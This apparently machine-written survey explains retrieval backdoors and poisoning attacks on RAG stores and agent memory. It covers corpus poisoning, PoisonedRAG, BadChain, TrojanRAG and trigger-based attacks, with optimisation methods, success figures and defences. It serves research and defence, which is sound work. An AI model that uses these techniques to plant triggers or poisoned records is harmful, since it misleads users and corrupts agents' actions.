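# Optimized retrieval triggers that backdoor agent memory and RAG stores

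## How an AI system retrieves records, and what a retrieval backdoor is

A retrieval backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in an AI system that looks up stored text before it answers or acts. The lookup works normally for most queries. But when a query contains the trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or topic, the lookup returns a record the attacker chose, and a language model reads that record as part of its input. The systems at risk include chatbots that search a document collection. They also include agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools and often keep a memory of earlier work.

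This arrangement is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) connected a language model to a store of 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia. Much of RAG's appeal is that the operator can replace or extend the store without retraining the model. But anyone else who can add text to the store can also get that text into the model's input.

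### Embeddings and top-k retrieval

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The neural network that produces embeddings is called an embedding model, or encoder. In the usual design, described by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, a pretrained language model computes one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a pooling step merges these into a single vector of the same length for any text, short or long. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, used 768 numbers per text. Their system, DPR, could match a question about the "bad guy" in a film to a passage that uses the word "villain" instead, which a keyword search would probably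 miss.

Before any query arrives, the operator cuts the documents into chunks, embeds each chunk and saves the vectors in a database. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, call this stage indexing. In top-k retrieval, the retriever embeds each query, compares it with the stored vectors and returns the k records whose vectors are most similar to it. Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10.

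The common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| |r|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Some retrievers, such as DPR, instead use the dot product q · r, which equals the cosine if every vector has length one.

As a simplified example, suppose each embedding is a point on a circle of radius one, described by a single angle. Two benign records are at 0 and 40 degrees, and a query is at 10 degrees. The query's cosine similarity is cos 10° = 0.98 with the record at 0 degrees and cos 30° = 0.87 with the record at 40 degrees. With k = 1 the retriever returns the record at 0 degrees; with k = 2 it returns both. It returns the k nearest records however far away they are, and it doesn't check whether they are true.

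In a RAG system, the retrieved text goes into the prompt with the user's question. Agents often use their records differently. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacked agents that store each record as a pair, with a past task as the search key and the solution the agent found for it. One encoder embeds both the new task and the stored keys. The k best pairs go into the prompt as worked examples, which the language model uses to pick its next action. One of these agents, built for driving, could draw on about 23,000 past experiences. A poisoned record in this kind of memory is arguably worse than a false or slanted passage in a document store, because the model is given the examples to follow.

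### How an encoder learns what counts as close

Two encoders can put the same sentence in quite different places, because the layout comes out of training. The predominant method is contrastive: training pulls matching pairs of query and passage together and pushes non-matching pairs apart. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, give the standard loss, known as InfoNCE:

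L = −log [ exp(s(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, p)/τ) ]

Here s is the similarity, p⁺ is the matching passage, and the sum runs over the matching passage and all the non-matching ones. The fraction is the matching passage's share of the total score, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the share. Suppose the record at 0 degrees on the circle is the right one for the query and the record at 40 degrees is wrong. Their cosines with the query are 0.98 and 0.87. With τ = 1, the right record gets only about 53 percent of the score. With τ = 0.02, the value *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses, it gets more than 99 percent.

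How well an encoder retrieves depends heavily on which wrong passages are used to train it. Wischounig and colleagues cite scores on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, where 1 would mean that the right passage always came first. The score was 0.261 after training with random wrong passages, 0.299 with ones that shared keywords with the query, and 0.330 with ones that were hard for the encoder itself to distinguish from right ones.

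The alternative is to train the retriever end to end with the language model. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) gave their system sentences with words blanked out and let it retrieve documents to help fill the gaps, without labelling any document as relevant. Training raised a document's score for an input if the document made the correct word more probable than retrieval did on average, and lowered the score if it made the word less probable. Closeness in such an encoder reflects usefulness to the language model, whereas in a contrastive encoder it reflects the pairs that someone supplied.

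The two overlap in practice. Lewis and colleagues started from DPR, a contrastive retriever, and then adjusted only its query encoder along with the language model. The distinction still matters for attacks that exploit the layout of one particular encoder's embedding space, and Chen and colleagues used it to group the encoders they tested.

### What makes it a backdoor

The term "backdoor" comes from attacks on model training. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays an outsider to train a neural network and then checks its accuracy on held-out data. A dishonest trainer wants the network to pass this check but to produce different outputs from an honestly trained network whenever the input has a secret property, called the trigger. The paper's traffic-sign classifier lost less than 1 percent of its accuracy on clean images but could misclassify a stop sign with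 a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The user's check could not reveal this fault because the held-out images had no such stickers.

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BadRAG*, carried the idea over to the lookup and called the result a retrieval backdoor. Two conditions define it:

- A triggered query, one that contains the trigger, brings up a poisoned record among its top k.
- A benign query, one without the trigger, does not.

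Meeting either condition alone achieves less. An attacker could write a passage that nearly every query retrieves, but someone would notice it appearing so often. An attacker could also tie a passage to one exact question, but Xue and colleagues object that it may fail when a user words the question differently.

If a poisoned record sits at 120 degrees on the circle, its cosine with the benign query at 10 degrees is −0.34. The benign records score 0.98 and 0.87, so the retriever does not return the poisoned record at k = 1 or k = 2. If adding the trigger moves the query to 115 degrees, its cosine with the poisoned record rises above 0.99, while the nearest benign record scores 0.26, so both conditions hold.

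An attacker can bring this about by altering any of three things.

An attacker can put the backdoor in the retriever's weights by training the encoder to place triggered queries next to a chosen record, as in TrojanRAG (2024). The victim then has to install that encoder. The change can be hard to see from outside. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), backdoor training changed the answer score on clean questions by at most 1.92 points, while the trigger lowered the score by 18.8 to 30.9 points.

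An attacker can also leave the encoder unchanged and rewrite the text of the record until its embedding is close to the embeddings of queries that contain the trigger. BadRAG and Phantom, both from 2024, work this way. The trigger can be an ordinary name or topic, so users will type it without any help from the attacker.

An attacker can also optimize the trigger string itself. AgentPoison searches for a string that, when added to almost any query, moves the query's embedding into a region away from the benign records, and it plants records whose keys contain the same string. An optimized string gives the attacker more control over where queries land, but users have no reason to type it, so the attacker needs some way to get it into their queries.

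Under a strict definition, an attack is a backdoor only if it changes a model's weights. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, describes backdoors as training-time attacks that add hidden behaviour to a model. BadRAG and AgentPoison do not train or alter any model. The name still fits them because the system behaves normally until a trigger appears, but a defender who inspects the weights will find no signs of tampering because the tampering is in the store.

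### White-box access and perplexity

Fitting a record or trigger to an encoder usually requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights. The attacker can then compute gradients, which estimate how replacing one token with another would change the embedding, and use them to pick promising replacements over many rounds. An encoder offered only as an online service returns embeddings but not gradients.

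Xue and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic because many operators run encoders that anyone can download for free. That seems right for those operators. For the rest, the attacker has to optimize against one encoder and hope the attack transfers, meaning that it also works against a different one.

This kind of search picks tokens for their effect on the embedding, so the result may not read like language. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It equals e raised to the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, while a jumble of unrelated word pieces might get 1/5,000 for every token and have a perplexity of 5,000. A defender can therefore discard texts with high perplexity. Attackers know this too,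 and Chen and colleagues built a perplexity limit into their search.

### Measuring success

Four measures recur in the experiments:

- The retrieval success rate is the share of triggered queries that retrieve poisoned records.
- Success given retrieval is the share of those retrievals after which the model does what the attacker wanted.
- The end-to-end success rate is the share of all triggered queries that end in the attacker's intended output or effect.
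- Benign accuracy is the share of benign queries that the system still handles correctly after the poisoning.

Benign accuracy means little without the unpoisoned system's score for comparison. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a healthcare agent's benign accuracy was 72.9 percent under attack, only 0.1 percentage points lower than before.

Whether a retrieval counts as a success depends on how many of the retrieved records must be poisoned. At k = 2, the triggered query on the circle returns the poisoned record and the benign one at 40 degrees. That is a success if one poisoned record is enough and a failure if both must be poisoned. Chen and colleagues report the stricter rate, although the retrieval goal in their optimization requires only one poisoned record. In *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark of poisoning in agent memories, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) count a retrieval as successful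 if even one item preserves a fragment of the planted text. Rates based on these different criteria are not directly comparable.

A high retrieval rate also need not mean a high end-to-end rate. If the attack can work only through the retrieved record, then

end-to-end rate = retrieval rate × success given retrieval

and a small second factor drags the product down. Yang and colleagues planted one malicious instruction in an agent's working material and followed it through later tasks. Their attack used no trigger, so the rates cover all the later tasks, but the arithmetic is the same. With a memory system called A-MEM and GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model, planted content came back in 89.84 percent of later tasks. It affected behaviour in only 23.39 percent of those cases, and so in 21.02 percent of the tasks overall.

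The second factor, success given retrieval, can also change with little change in the first. In an attack on another memory system, Letta, an automated process rewrote the instruction to make it more effective. Retrieval rose only from about 65 to 72 percent, but success given retrieval rose from 24 to 64 percent, which raised the end-to-end rate from 15 to 46 percent.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows even more clearly that retrieving a poisoned record doesn't guarantee a successful attack. On a set of queries far removed from the attacker's goal, embedding search found the poisoned memory every time, but the attack succeeded in only 27.5 percent of cases. A retrieved record is only one part of what the model reads, and the model may treat it as irrelevant or not act on it.

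An agent may generate the action an attacker wants without causing the intended harm. Chen and colleagues report that when the healthcare agent ran on GPT-3.5, retrieval succeeded in 98.9 percent of tests, and the agent generated the target action in 97.9 percent of those cases. The end-to-end success rate, which counts only tests where the action had its intended effect on the environment, was 58.3 percent. Nearly all the failures therefore came after the agent had generated the target action.

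Some agents use a selective memory, which extracts and rewrites facts before storing them, so an attacker's text may be lost before retrieval. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Mem0, a system of this type, kept some trace of the planted instruction in 60.75 percent of runs, while the four other systems did so in nearly all runs. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) splits an attack into writing, retrieval and use. It treats retrieval as a way to diagnose where an attempt failed, not as proof that the attempt succeeded.

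## Poisoned passages without a trigger, 2023 to early 2024

By early 2024, researchers had used separate attacks to make a retriever return planted text and to make a language model misbehave whenever a trigger appeared. Corpus poisoning and PoisonedRAG controlled what the retriever returned, without using a trigger. BadChain used a trigger, but its attacker edited the model's prompt directly, so the attack involved no retrieval.

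### Corpus poisoning: one passage for every query

In corpus poisoning, the attacker adds a few passages to a store of millions and wants them to come up for queries the attacker has never seen. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, treated this as an optimization problem. Their attacker collects a set Q of sample queries and looks for the passage a with the highest average similarity to them:

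maximize (1/|Q|) Σ E_q(q) · E_p(a)

Here E_q and E_p are the encoders for queries and passages, and the sum runs over the queries in Q. An average of dot products equals the dot product with the average, so the attacker has a single target, the mean of the query embeddings. To make several passages, Zhong and colleagues grouped similar queries and aimed one passage at each group.

One passage can outrank millions of others on questions about basketball, plant biology and film casts alike, in large part because of the length of its vector. The retrievers in these tests scored passages by dot product, which grows with the length of the vectors as well as with how closely they line up. Suppose the query vector and every normal passage vector have length 1, so a normal passage can score at most 1. A passage vector of length 3 that points 60 degrees away from the query still scores 3 × cos 60°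 = 1.5.

The poisoned passages had unusually long vectors in the tests on Contriever, an embedding model trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of all passage vectors, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4 to 0.6 percent, while retrieval accuracy without an attack fell only from 56.7 to 53.4 percent. An attacker who knew about the cap, unlike the one in this test, might do better.

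### How HotFlip chooses replacements

Finding such a passage is hard because an attacker has to replace whole tokens and can't make the tiny adjustments that are possible with pixels when attacking an image classifier. Trying every replacement would be slow, because a passage of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about three million single swaps, and each would require a separate run of the encoder.

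In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) estimated the effect of all the swaps at once. They attacked text classifiers, mainly ones that read text character by character. In one example, changing one letter of "mood" changed the classifier's label for a news item from "World", with 57 percent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95 percent.

The method works because a neural network first turns each token into a list of numbers, and those numbers can vary continuously. The gradient describes how the network's output would change if they moved slightly in any direction. For a retriever, the estimated effect of replacing token t with token t′ is

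change in similarity ≈ (e_t′ − e_t) · g

where e_t and e_t′ are the lists of numbers for the two tokens and g is the gradient of the similarity at that position. Suppose g is (2, −1) and the current token is (0.2, 0.2). Replacing it with a token at (0.5, 0.1) should raise the similarity by 0.7, and replacing it with one at (0.1, 0.6) should lower it by 0.6. One run of the network forwards and one backwards supply the gradient, and the rest is cheap multiplication.

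These estimates can be wrong because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and swapping a token is a large change. Zhong and colleagues therefore used them only to shortlist replacement tokens. They computed the true similarity for each candidate, kept the best one, and repeated the process at another position in the passage.

The resulting passages are mostly strings of unrelated words, and a small language model, GPT-2, could separate them from Wikipedia passages almost perfectly.

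### What corpus poisoning achieved

Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful on a query if at least one poisoned passage appeared in the top 20. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas later reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025). The table gives success rates, in percent, on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with answers in Wikipedia.

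| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | 50 passages, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 | 96.0 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 7.0 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 | 34.5 |

With 500 passages, less than 0.02 percent of the store, the rate reached at least 50 percent for all five retrievers. Passages made with Natural Questions also worked in other stores that used Contriever. In a finance collection, 50 of them reached 94.1 percent of queries. The passages rarely worked against a different embedding model.

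The rerun mostly agrees with the original. The main exception is the further-trained Contriever, for which Li and colleagues got 48.4 percent with a single passage, compared with 0.5 percent in the original. They suspect a typing error. They also cut the time to make one passage from four hours to 15 minutes by aiming directly at the mean of each batch of queries.

The single-passage result is largely specific to Contriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested nine retrievers with a stronger attack and found Contriever abnormally vulnerable. They also found that reaching all kinds of queries at once takes a relatively large number of poisoned passages.

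Garbled text at the top of the results is a nuisance but conveys no message to the reader or the language model, so Zhong and colleagues also tested passages that opened with a fixed false message, optimizing only the remaining text. Success against Contriever fell to 11.7 percent with one passage and 59.6 percent with ten. They concluded that users would see the message after two or three queries. That fits the figure for ten passages, but with one passage it would take eight or nine queries on average.

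The wide reach also makes the attack easy to notice. At a success rate of 84.2 percent, an operator who looked at the top 20 results for three random queries would have about a 0.4 percent chance of missing the poisoned passage. The attack also degrades normal use, since each poisoned passage takes the place of a real one.

### PoisonedRAG: several passages for one question

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) targets fewer questions in order to control the answer. The attacker picks one question and one false answer, then plants several texts meant to make the system give that answer. The retriever must return each text for the question, and the language model must give the false answer after reading it.

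These conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question is the closest possible match for it but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts. One is a short passage, written by a language model, that presents the false answer as fact. The other is meant to get the text retrieved. An attacker without access to the retriever uses the question itself for this part. An attacker with white-box access can start from the question and adjust it with HotFlip.

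In the main experiment, the attacker planted five texts per question in a store of about 2.7 million, and the retriever returned five, so poisoned texts could fill the model's whole context. Without access to the retriever, the attack produced the false answer for 97 percent of 100 target questions from Natural Questions, both with PaLM 2 and with GPT-4, which were leading models at the time. With PaLM 2, the rate was 99 percent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and 91 percent on MS MARCO. With white-box access to the retriever, the rates on the three datasets were 97, 94 and 90 percent, so having the retriever's weights seems to help little when the attacker already knows the question.

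Zou and colleagues also tested simpler texts, and the results on Natural Questions show why both parts matter:

- Copies of the question took all five places in the results but produced the false answer only 3 percent of the time.
- Texts made by Zhong and colleagues' method took 99 percent of the places and produced it 1 percent of the time.
- The false passage without the question took only 48 percent of the places but still succeeded 69 percent of the time.

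On HotpotQA the false passage alone succeeded every time, so the added question isn't always necessary.

The attack's success also depends on how much of the retrieved context is poisoned. When the retriever returned 50 texts and only five could be poisoned, success on HotpotQA fell to 41 percent. *PoisonedRAG* reasonably counts this as a failure of the defence, but the drop also shows that much of the headline success rate depended on planting as many texts as the retriever returns. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricted the attacker to one poisoned text per question to make the attack more feasible and less conspicuous.

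### Does rewording the question defeat it?

Xue and colleagues illustrate their objection about rewording with the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" They write that the attack will fail if the user instead asks who holds the position of CEO at OpenAI. The main text of *BadRAG* reports no test of this claim.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues tested rewording as a defence. They had GPT-4 write five new versions of each target question and ran these against the texts planted for the original wording. The table shows the results, in percent, for the attacker without access to the retriever.

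| Question set | Poisoned share of retrieved texts, original wording | Same, reworded | False answers, original wording | Same, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 96 | 83 | 97 | 87 |
| HotpotQA | 100 | 100 | 99 | 93 |
| MS MARCO | 89 | 70 | 91 | 79 |

Rewording lowers the attack's success rate by 6 to 12 percentage points, so the claim in *BadRAG* is wrong as stated. This is expected from a retriever that matches meanings rather than exact words. On HotpotQA, the retriever returned as many poisoned texts as before, so the drop there came entirely from how the language model responded to them.

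The test was limited to Contriever, and GPT-4's versions of the questions presumably stayed closer in meaning to the originals than some real users' questions would. An agent that writes its own search queries may be harder to attack. When Zou and colleagues attacked one that alternates between reasoning and searching, success fell to 72 percent on Natural Questions, 58 percent on HotpotQA and 52 percent on MS MARCO, but they didn't separate the effect of the agent's wording from that of its other differences.

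PoisonedRAG works on many wordings of a targeted question but rarely affects other questions. Zou and colleagues tested 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. The retriever returned a poisoned text for only 0.3 percent of them, and none of the answers changed. When the attacker had white-box access, the retriever returned a poisoned text for 0.9 percent of the questions, and 0.4 percent of the answers changed. This narrow reach makes the attack far less conspicuous than corpus poisoning, but the attacker has to foresee every question and plant five texts for each, or 500 texts for 100 questions.

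Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that someone spreading misinformation about a public figure would want to reach all queries about that person, but those queries can't be listed in advance. Zou and colleagues left making texts for several questions at once to future work. *UniC-RAG* (2025) later targeted large sets of queries.

Xue and colleagues also object that PoisonedRAG plants a short factual answer for the model to copy, and a request to analyze a politician's immigration policy has no such answer. The rewording test doesn't address this objection. Zou and colleagues chose closed questions for their main tests because those are easier to score.

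### BadChain: a trigger with nothing to retrieve

Many prompts show a language model a few solved examples, with the reasoning written out, before asking a new question. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tampered with some of these examples by adding a trigger to the question and an extra step to the reasoning, then changing the final answer to match. For arithmetic problems, the extra step multiplied the correct result by 2.1. When a new question contained the trigger, the model tended to add the same step.

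Across six sets of reasoning problems, the attack succeeded on average in 97.0 percent of cases with GPT-4 and 76.6 percent with Llama 2, the least susceptible of the four models tested. The extra step was essential, since success never exceeded 18.3 percent when the attacker changed only the answers in the examples. These rates include cases where the final answer was not exactly the one the attacker intended. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, one version of the attack succeeded in 82.4 percent of cases with GPT-4 but produced the intended answer in only 47.1 percent, because the model first had to solve the problem correctly.

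Benign accuracy usually changed little. With the same version of the attack, GPT-4's score on school-level word problems fell from 91.2 to 90.9 percent. GPT-3.5's score on the difficult problems fell further, from 59.6 to 42.6 percent.

Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker can edit the user's prompt, for instance by running a prompt-writing service or intercepting messages to a chatbot. The attacker can therefore put tampered examples directly into the prompt. A tampered example stored in an agent's memory would reach the model only if it ranked in the top k retrieval results.

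BadChain's triggers do little to bring that about. Xiang and colleagues chose rare phrases and non-words with little connection to the surrounding text because these help the model associate the trigger with the extra step, not because of their effect on an embedding. Suppose such a phrase moves the query from 10 degrees to 15 on the circle used earlier. The benign records at 0 and 40 degrees then have cosines of 0.97 and 0.91 with the query, while the poisoned record at 120 degrees has −0.26, so the poisoned record is not retrieved at k = 2.

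Zhen Xiang and Bo Li worked on both BadChain and the later AgentPoison. In AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues write that BadChain's triggers "fail to guarantee the retrieval" of the planted examples, and they optimize their own trigger for retrieval.

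## Backdoors trained into the retriever: TrojanRAG and its successors, 2024 to 2026

BadChain's triggers did little to retrieve records because no encoder had been trained to respond to them. An attacker who trains the encoder can make it respond to almost any trigger, instead of searching for one that works on an existing encoder. In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe an attacker who trains a retriever, adds poisoned texts to the store it searches, and publishes the result on a model-sharing site. Victims download it and connect it to their own language model, which the attacker neither sees nor changes.

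### How TrojanRAG builds the backdoor

Cheng and colleagues used two types of trigger. One is a short nonsense string that the attacker types into a query. The other is an everyday phrase that people often use to begin a question, so users set off the backdoor without knowing it. A common phrase affects more people, but it also produces more wrong answers that someone might notice.

Each backdoor covers one kind of question. In the tests on factual questions, the target answer was one name for all triggered "who" questions, one country for "where" questions, and one year for "when" questions. One encoder therefore had to hold several backdoors.

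The poisoned texts came from a "teacher", a language model that writes training material, which was GPT-4 by default. It wrote five short texts supporting the false answer to each selected question. For Natural Questions, the attacker selected 1,200 training questions, about 2 percent of the total, and added 6,000 texts to a store of about 5.2 million.

The teacher also condensed each question, its answer and its texts into a triple of subject, relationship and object, such as (Ottawa, is the capital of, Canada), which Cheng and colleagues call a knowledge graph. During training, the triple served as an additional matching text for the question. It presumably gives the encoder a clearer target than a paragraph does, because it states the question's main terms and the answer in a few words. Benign questions also got triples, and retrieval improved for both benign and triggered queries.

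The attacker then trains the encoder with the contrastive method described earlier. For a triggered question, the matching passages are its poisoned texts, and the non-matching ones are random passages from the store. Benign questions keep their real passages. The total loss is a sum:

L = L_benign + L_1 + L_2 + … + L_n

Here L_i is the contrastive loss over questions that contain trigger i. The benign term keeps the rest of the embedding space in place. *DisarmRAG* (2025) describes a later attack of this kind and reports that fine-tuning a retriever directly often shifts the whole space and damages normal retrieval.

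### What TrojanRAG achieved

The main tests used DPR to retrieve five texts per query and passed them to language models of about 7 billion parameters that were current in early 2024. The table gives percentages for Natural Questions. An answer to a triggered query counts as a hit if it contains the attacker's target anywhere.

| Language model | Target in answer, clean system | Target, nonsense trigger | Target, phrase trigger | Benign accuracy, clean system | Benign accuracy, nonsense trigger | Benign accuracy, phrase trigger |
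|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 42.0 | 39.3 | 43.8 |
| Llama 2 | 1.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 40.8 | 36.8 | 41.5 |
| ChatGLM | 57.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 43.5 | 40.4 | 45.7 |
| Gemma | 2.5 | 76.5 | 86.0 | 50.5 | 49.4 | 44.3 |

With no attack, 57 percent of ChatGLM's answers already contained the target, compared with 10 percent or less on the other three sets of factual questions. Cheng and colleagues don't explain this unusually high baseline, and it makes ChatGLM's 83.5 percent much less impressive than it looks.

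The baseline is a bigger problem. The clean system had neither the backdoored retriever nor the poisoned texts, so the jump from 5 to 90 percent combines the effects of both. An ordinary retriever might also have returned many of these texts, since the teacher wrote them to match particular questions. PoisonedRAG reached 97 percent on Natural Questions with an ordinary retriever and texts written to match the questions. Isolating the effect of training would require running an unmodified DPR on the poisoned store, and the main results don't include that test.

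With Vicuna and the nonsense triggers, the hit rate was 75.0 percent on HotpotQA and 98.7 percent on a set of film reviews, all of which the attacker wanted classified as positive. Asking Vicuna to reason step by step raised the hit rate on Natural Questions from 90.0 to 96.5 percent, apparently because it then followed the poisoned texts more closely.

Cheng and colleagues graph clean retrieval performance and conclude that the backdoor preserved it on every task. The answers to clean queries also mostly held up, with scores changing by a few points in either direction. Among the exceptions, ChatGLM's benign accuracy on the film reviews fell from 97.1 to 85.9 percent with the nonsense triggers, a drop that an operator running a routine check would probably notice.

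They also used the backdoor to draw harmful answers from models that usually refuse such requests. GPT-4 judged 29 to 92 percent of the answers harmful, depending on the model, when the requests contained the attacker's triggers, and less than 10 percent when they didn't. But the store for this test held about 2.5 million poisoned texts and only 1 million benign ones, so the results are weak evidence of what a small amount of poison could do.

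### Are the backdoors really orthogonal?

Cheng and colleagues call their joint training "orthogonal optimization" and offer a proof that the backdoors do not interfere with each other. Two vectors are orthogonal if their dot product is zero. In training, the idea is that a step made for one task should be at right angles to the gradients of all the others. If θ stands for the encoder's weights, g for the direction of the step, λ for its size and f_j for the loss on another task, then

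f_j(θ − λg) ≈ f_j(θ) − λ g · ∇f_j(θ)

When g · ∇f_j is zero, a small step along g barely affects the other task. Suppose the gradient for one backdoor is (−1, 1) and the gradient for another is (1, 0). Their dot product is −1, so a small step based on the first gradient helps the first backdoor but hurts the second. Removing the component of the first gradient that lies along (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), and a small step based on that still helps the first backdoor while barely affecting the second.

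The published algorithm does not remove that part. It sums the losses and follows the combined gradient, as in ordinary multi-task training. In their limitations section, Cheng and colleagues leave orthogonal gradients to future work.

The proof wrongly assumes that a neural encoder's loss is a convex function of its weights. It also treats zero covariance between the queries for different backdoors as a sign that the tasks are orthogonal, but independently drawn samples have zero covariance whether or not the tasks conflict.

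The proof also requires the step sizes to sum to infinity and their squares to sum to a finite number. The paper's schedule raises the step size to a peak p and then lowers it linearly to zero, over N steps in total. The step sizes sum to about pN/2 and their squares to about p²N/3. Both sums are finite if N is finite, and both grow without limit as N does, so no choice of N meets both conditions.

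Even if the conditions held, they would not imply Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that training reaches a point where the gradient of every task is close to zero. For example, a single weight θ could have two convex losses, (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². The first is lowest at θ = 1 and the second at θ = −1, so no value of θ makes both gradients zero.

The main experimental evidence is a set of plots that reduce the embeddings to a few dimensions, where queries with different triggers form separate clusters away from the benign ones. This suggests that the encoder can distinguish the triggers, but contrastive training would tend to produce such clusters even without orthogonality, and the plots do not measure gradients. The ablation tests vary the knowledge graph, the number of texts retrieved, the retriever and the language model, but they do not compare training with and without orthogonality.

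In another of the paper's tests, triggers were largely interchangeable, and even some outside the original set worked, which suggests that the backdoors are not independent. The encoder may have learned to match an unusual opening with a poisoned text and to use the rest of the question to select which one. If so, people could set off the backdoor by accident with phrases the attacker never chose. The results still support the weaker claim that one encoder can hold several backdoors without much damage to normal answers.

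### Grammatical errors as the trigger

Three months before TrojanRAG, *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) backdoored a retriever by tampering with the victim's training data, without touching the retriever's weights directly. The attacker adds grammatical errors to both the question and its correct passage in a fifth of the training pairs. Each question is still paired with its correct passage, so someone checking for mismatched pairs would find none.

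The contrastive loss pulls the two flawed texts together, so the encoder learns to treat shared errors as a sign that texts match. The attacker then plants passages with similar errors in the store. When a user's question contains an error, these passages rank higher even if they are unrelated to its subject.

Long and colleagues drew on 27 types of error found in essays by learners of English. They planted 10,000 passages in a store of 21 million, or 0.048 percent. The table shows the results for DPR, in percent. Retrieval counted as successful if at least one planted passage was returned.

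| Question set | Triggered queries, top 5 | Triggered queries, top 50 | Benign queries, top 5 | Correct passage in top 5 for benign queries, clean DPR | Same, backdoored DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 18.9 | 46.0 | 0.5 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| WebQuestions | 12.5 | 35.3 | 0.3 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
| CuratedTREC | 8.8 | 31.1 | 0.4 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| TriviaQA | 41.9 | 73.5 | 0.8 | 70.5 | 71.1 |
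| SQuAD | 52.2 | 74.0 | 1.5 | 33.5 | 34.1 |

Normal retrieval barely changed, but the trigger is much weaker than TrojanRAG's. To separate the effect of training from that of the planted passages, one test compared a clean and a backdoored Contriever on queries with errors. The clean one returned a planted passage in the top 25 for 8.9 percent of the queries, and the backdoored one for 35.5 percent. So even a clean encoder somewhat favors passages with errors when the query has errors, and the training roughly quadruples the retrieval rate.

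The backdoor's strength depends heavily on how the victim trains the retriever. Hard negatives, the wrong passages that improve an ordinary retriever, also strengthen this backdoor. On WebQuestions, training with hard negatives alone raised the attack's top-5 success rate from 12.5 to 59.9 percent. The usual alternative takes wrong passages from other pairs in the same training batch. Some of those pairs also contain errors, so the encoder learns to push flawed texts apart. Hard negatives come almost entirely from clean text, so they don't train the encoder to do this. They also made the attack less stealthy, because 14.5 percent of benign queries then returned a planted passage.

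Rewording the query removes the trigger. In a smaller test store, the attack's top-5 success rate fell from 6.6 to 0.1 percent after ChatGPT paraphrased the queries. Long and colleagues doubt that operators would think to paraphrase queries in advance. But an agent that writes its own search queries would probably correct most of the mistakes that form the trigger anyway.

Their experiments measured only retrieval. A planted passage on an unrelated subject might suit someone who wants to show readers spam or abuse, but a language model could easily ignore it.

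### A topic as the trigger

Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, planted a document that the language model should be more likely to use because it contains an instruction to the model, such as to recommend a link or advertise a product. The trigger is the topic of the user's question. The attacker supplies this one document and a fine-tuning dataset that marks it as the correct match for questions on that topic, and the victim trains the retriever on the dataset.

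The tests covered two topics, Alzheimer's disease and nutrition, on a medical collection of 3,633 documents and on HotpotQA's store of more than 5 million. The backdoored retriever ranked the planted document first for 97 to 100 percent of questions on the topic. When the attacker added documents without changing the retriever, a planted document ranked first for 63 percent of Alzheimer's questions in the medical collection and 17 percent in HotpotQA. For nutrition questions, the figures were 14 and 6 percent.

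This comparison probably overstates the advantage of a backdoor. The second attack used passages that ChatGPT wrote on the topic but did not optimize them against the encoder. Attacks that optimize passages this way without changing the retriever had appeared earlier in 2024.

Fine-tuning on the poisoned data slightly improved the retriever's results on benign queries in the medical collection. A relevant document ranked first for 48 percent of these queries before fine-tuning, 52 percent after fine-tuning on clean data, and 51 or 52 percent after fine-tuning on poisoned data. On HotpotQA, the figure was 82 percent throughout. A developer who compared these scores before and after fine-tuning would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

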